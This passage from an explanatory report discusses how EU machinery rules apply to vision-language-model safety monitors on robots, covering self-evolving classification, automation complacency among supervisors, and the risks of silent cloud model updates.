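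Two of its categories could include a VLM monitor: safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. A notified body, an independent organization that a government has approved for this work, must assess both, as the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm. For a second list of products, which includes ordinary devices for detecting people, manufacturers can do the assessment themselves if they fully apply harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

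It is unclear whether a VLM with fixed weights counts as self-evolving. In a recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, the European Union exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out certain automated functions. A fixed VLM doesn't learn in service, but it can answer questions about any picture, so "certain automated functions" describes it poorly. Intertek (2025), a testing company, counts systems that finished training before deployment as self-evolving if their design lets them adapt their behavior based on that training. AESOP would be easier to classify if it learned from the slow reasoner's dismissals, as Sinha and colleagues suggest for a later version, because its detector would then change while the robot was in use.

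Official guidance on these questions is incomplete. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, lists a sheet on these two categories. IBF Solutions, a company that advises manufacturers on product rules, reports that the Commission's guide to the regulation exists only as draft chapters, with the final version due in the fourth quarter.

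Some requirements are directly relevant to monitors, however the classification turns out. The European Union requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command" if the network connection fails. A cloud VLM that counted as a protective device could not just stop responding. AlphaAdj's expiry rule would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, because it makes the robot less cautious when the VLM stops answering. For self-evolving machinery, the control system must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. With a VLM, the data would presumably be the images, prompts and verdicts.

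The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, stopped the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that this temporarily leaves manufacturers without AI-specific rules for safety functions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full, though no harmonized standards on AI exist yet under the regulation.

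The gap is real, but it also affects AI in other regulated products, because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for them to August 2, 2028. Machinery will be worse off only if the Commission issues its rules late or makes them weaker. In the meantime, the duty to involve a notified body applies to any monitor that counts as self-evolving.

### An uncertified monitor above a certified layer

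The best argument for using a VLM before it can be certified is that the alternative is often no protection. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots meets 20 semantic hazards a year that its certified sensors can't recognize. A monitor with the 15 percent miss rate would miss about 3 of them, so waiting for certification would mean accepting about 17 avoidable events a year. With one-way authority, the monitor can't weaken the guarantee against collisions, and if the fallback is harmless, its false alarms only waste time. Its records would also provide data that a later certification would need, covering both long stretches of ordinary operation and rare real hazards.

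A supervisor who has watched the monitor catch several hazards may stop looking for them, which human-factors researchers call automation complacency. Suppose the supervisor alone would catch 90 percent of hazards and the monitor alone would catch 85 percent. If the supervisor stays just as attentive and their errors are independent, the two together miss only 1.5 percent. If the supervisor comes to rely on the monitor and catches only 20 percent of the hazards it misses, 12 percent get through, compared with 10 percent without a monitor. In this example, adding the monitor increases the number of missed hazards if the supervisor catches fewer than about a third of those it misses.

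Managers can cause the same problem by assigning more robots to each supervisor or raising the speed limit. Such changes are easier to prevent than a loss of attention, because the operator can require that every speed, distance and staffing level be acceptable with the VLM switched off. If the safety argument fails without the VLM, the VLM is a safety function, even if it isn't labeled as one in the manual. To check whether supervisors are still paying attention, the operator can occasionally stage a harmless hazard, suppress the monitor's alarm, and record whether the supervisor notices.

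The argument for the extra layer is stronger for a robot that nobody is watching, such as one in a warehouse at night, than for a remotely supervised vessel. The vessel's supervisor provides much of the protection, and the extra layer could make them less attentive.

Describing the monitor as an extra may not exempt it from EU rules. The EU now defines a component as performing a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and a monitor for burning roofs or people behind pallets has that purpose. The Machinery Regulation's own definition depends on whether a failure could increase the risk that the function is meant to reduce. The failure of a monitor that people have come to rely on could do that.

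### When the model changes

Developers replace VLMs every few months, while a robot may work for ten years. With one-way authority, the proof for the verified layer still holds after a replacement because it never depended on the VLM. The measured links do depend on the VLM, so a new model needs new measurements of which anomalies it detects and which fallbacks it chooses.

Changing a model can also affect links that seem unrelated to judgment. If a new model reasons for longer, more verdicts will miss AESOP's deadline, and the theorem's condition will fail more often. If a provider replaces an embedding model, the new vectors will not be comparable with those in the robot's store. The detector may then flag everything or nothing until engineers rebuild the store and reset the thresholds. FORTRESS faces this risk when it uses an online embedding service.

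Hodge and colleagues argue that developers must maintain a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, for as long as the system operates. They also call for an update strategy that defines how to respond immediately to a monitor's alert, assess its impact and fix the cause. Changing the model should trigger the same process even without an alert.

The Machinery Regulation handles planned updates better than silent ones. When a manufacturer assesses a machine's risks, it should include the software updates it foresees at the time of sale. An unplanned change can count as a "substantial modification" if it creates a hazard or increases a risk and makes new protective measures necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. The European Union then expects whoever made the change to carry out a new conformity assessment. A cloud provider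 could update its model and double a monitor's miss rate without meeting this definition, and it may not know that a robot is using the model.

Record-keeping rules have the same gap. The European Union requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded to a machine, available for five years after each upload. A cloud model runs on the provider's servers and isn't uploaded to the robot, and a manufacturer can't log a version number that the provider doesn't disclose.

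A model with downloadable weights avoids the problem because it changes only when the operator replaces it. For a cloud model, the operator can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of its retirement. The operator can also send the same 100 images of known hazards and ordinary scenes every night and compare the answers one by one. Some answers vary by chance, but a sudden jump in differences suggests the model has changed. Until engineers have repeated their measurements, the robot should work at speeds and distances acceptable without a VLM.
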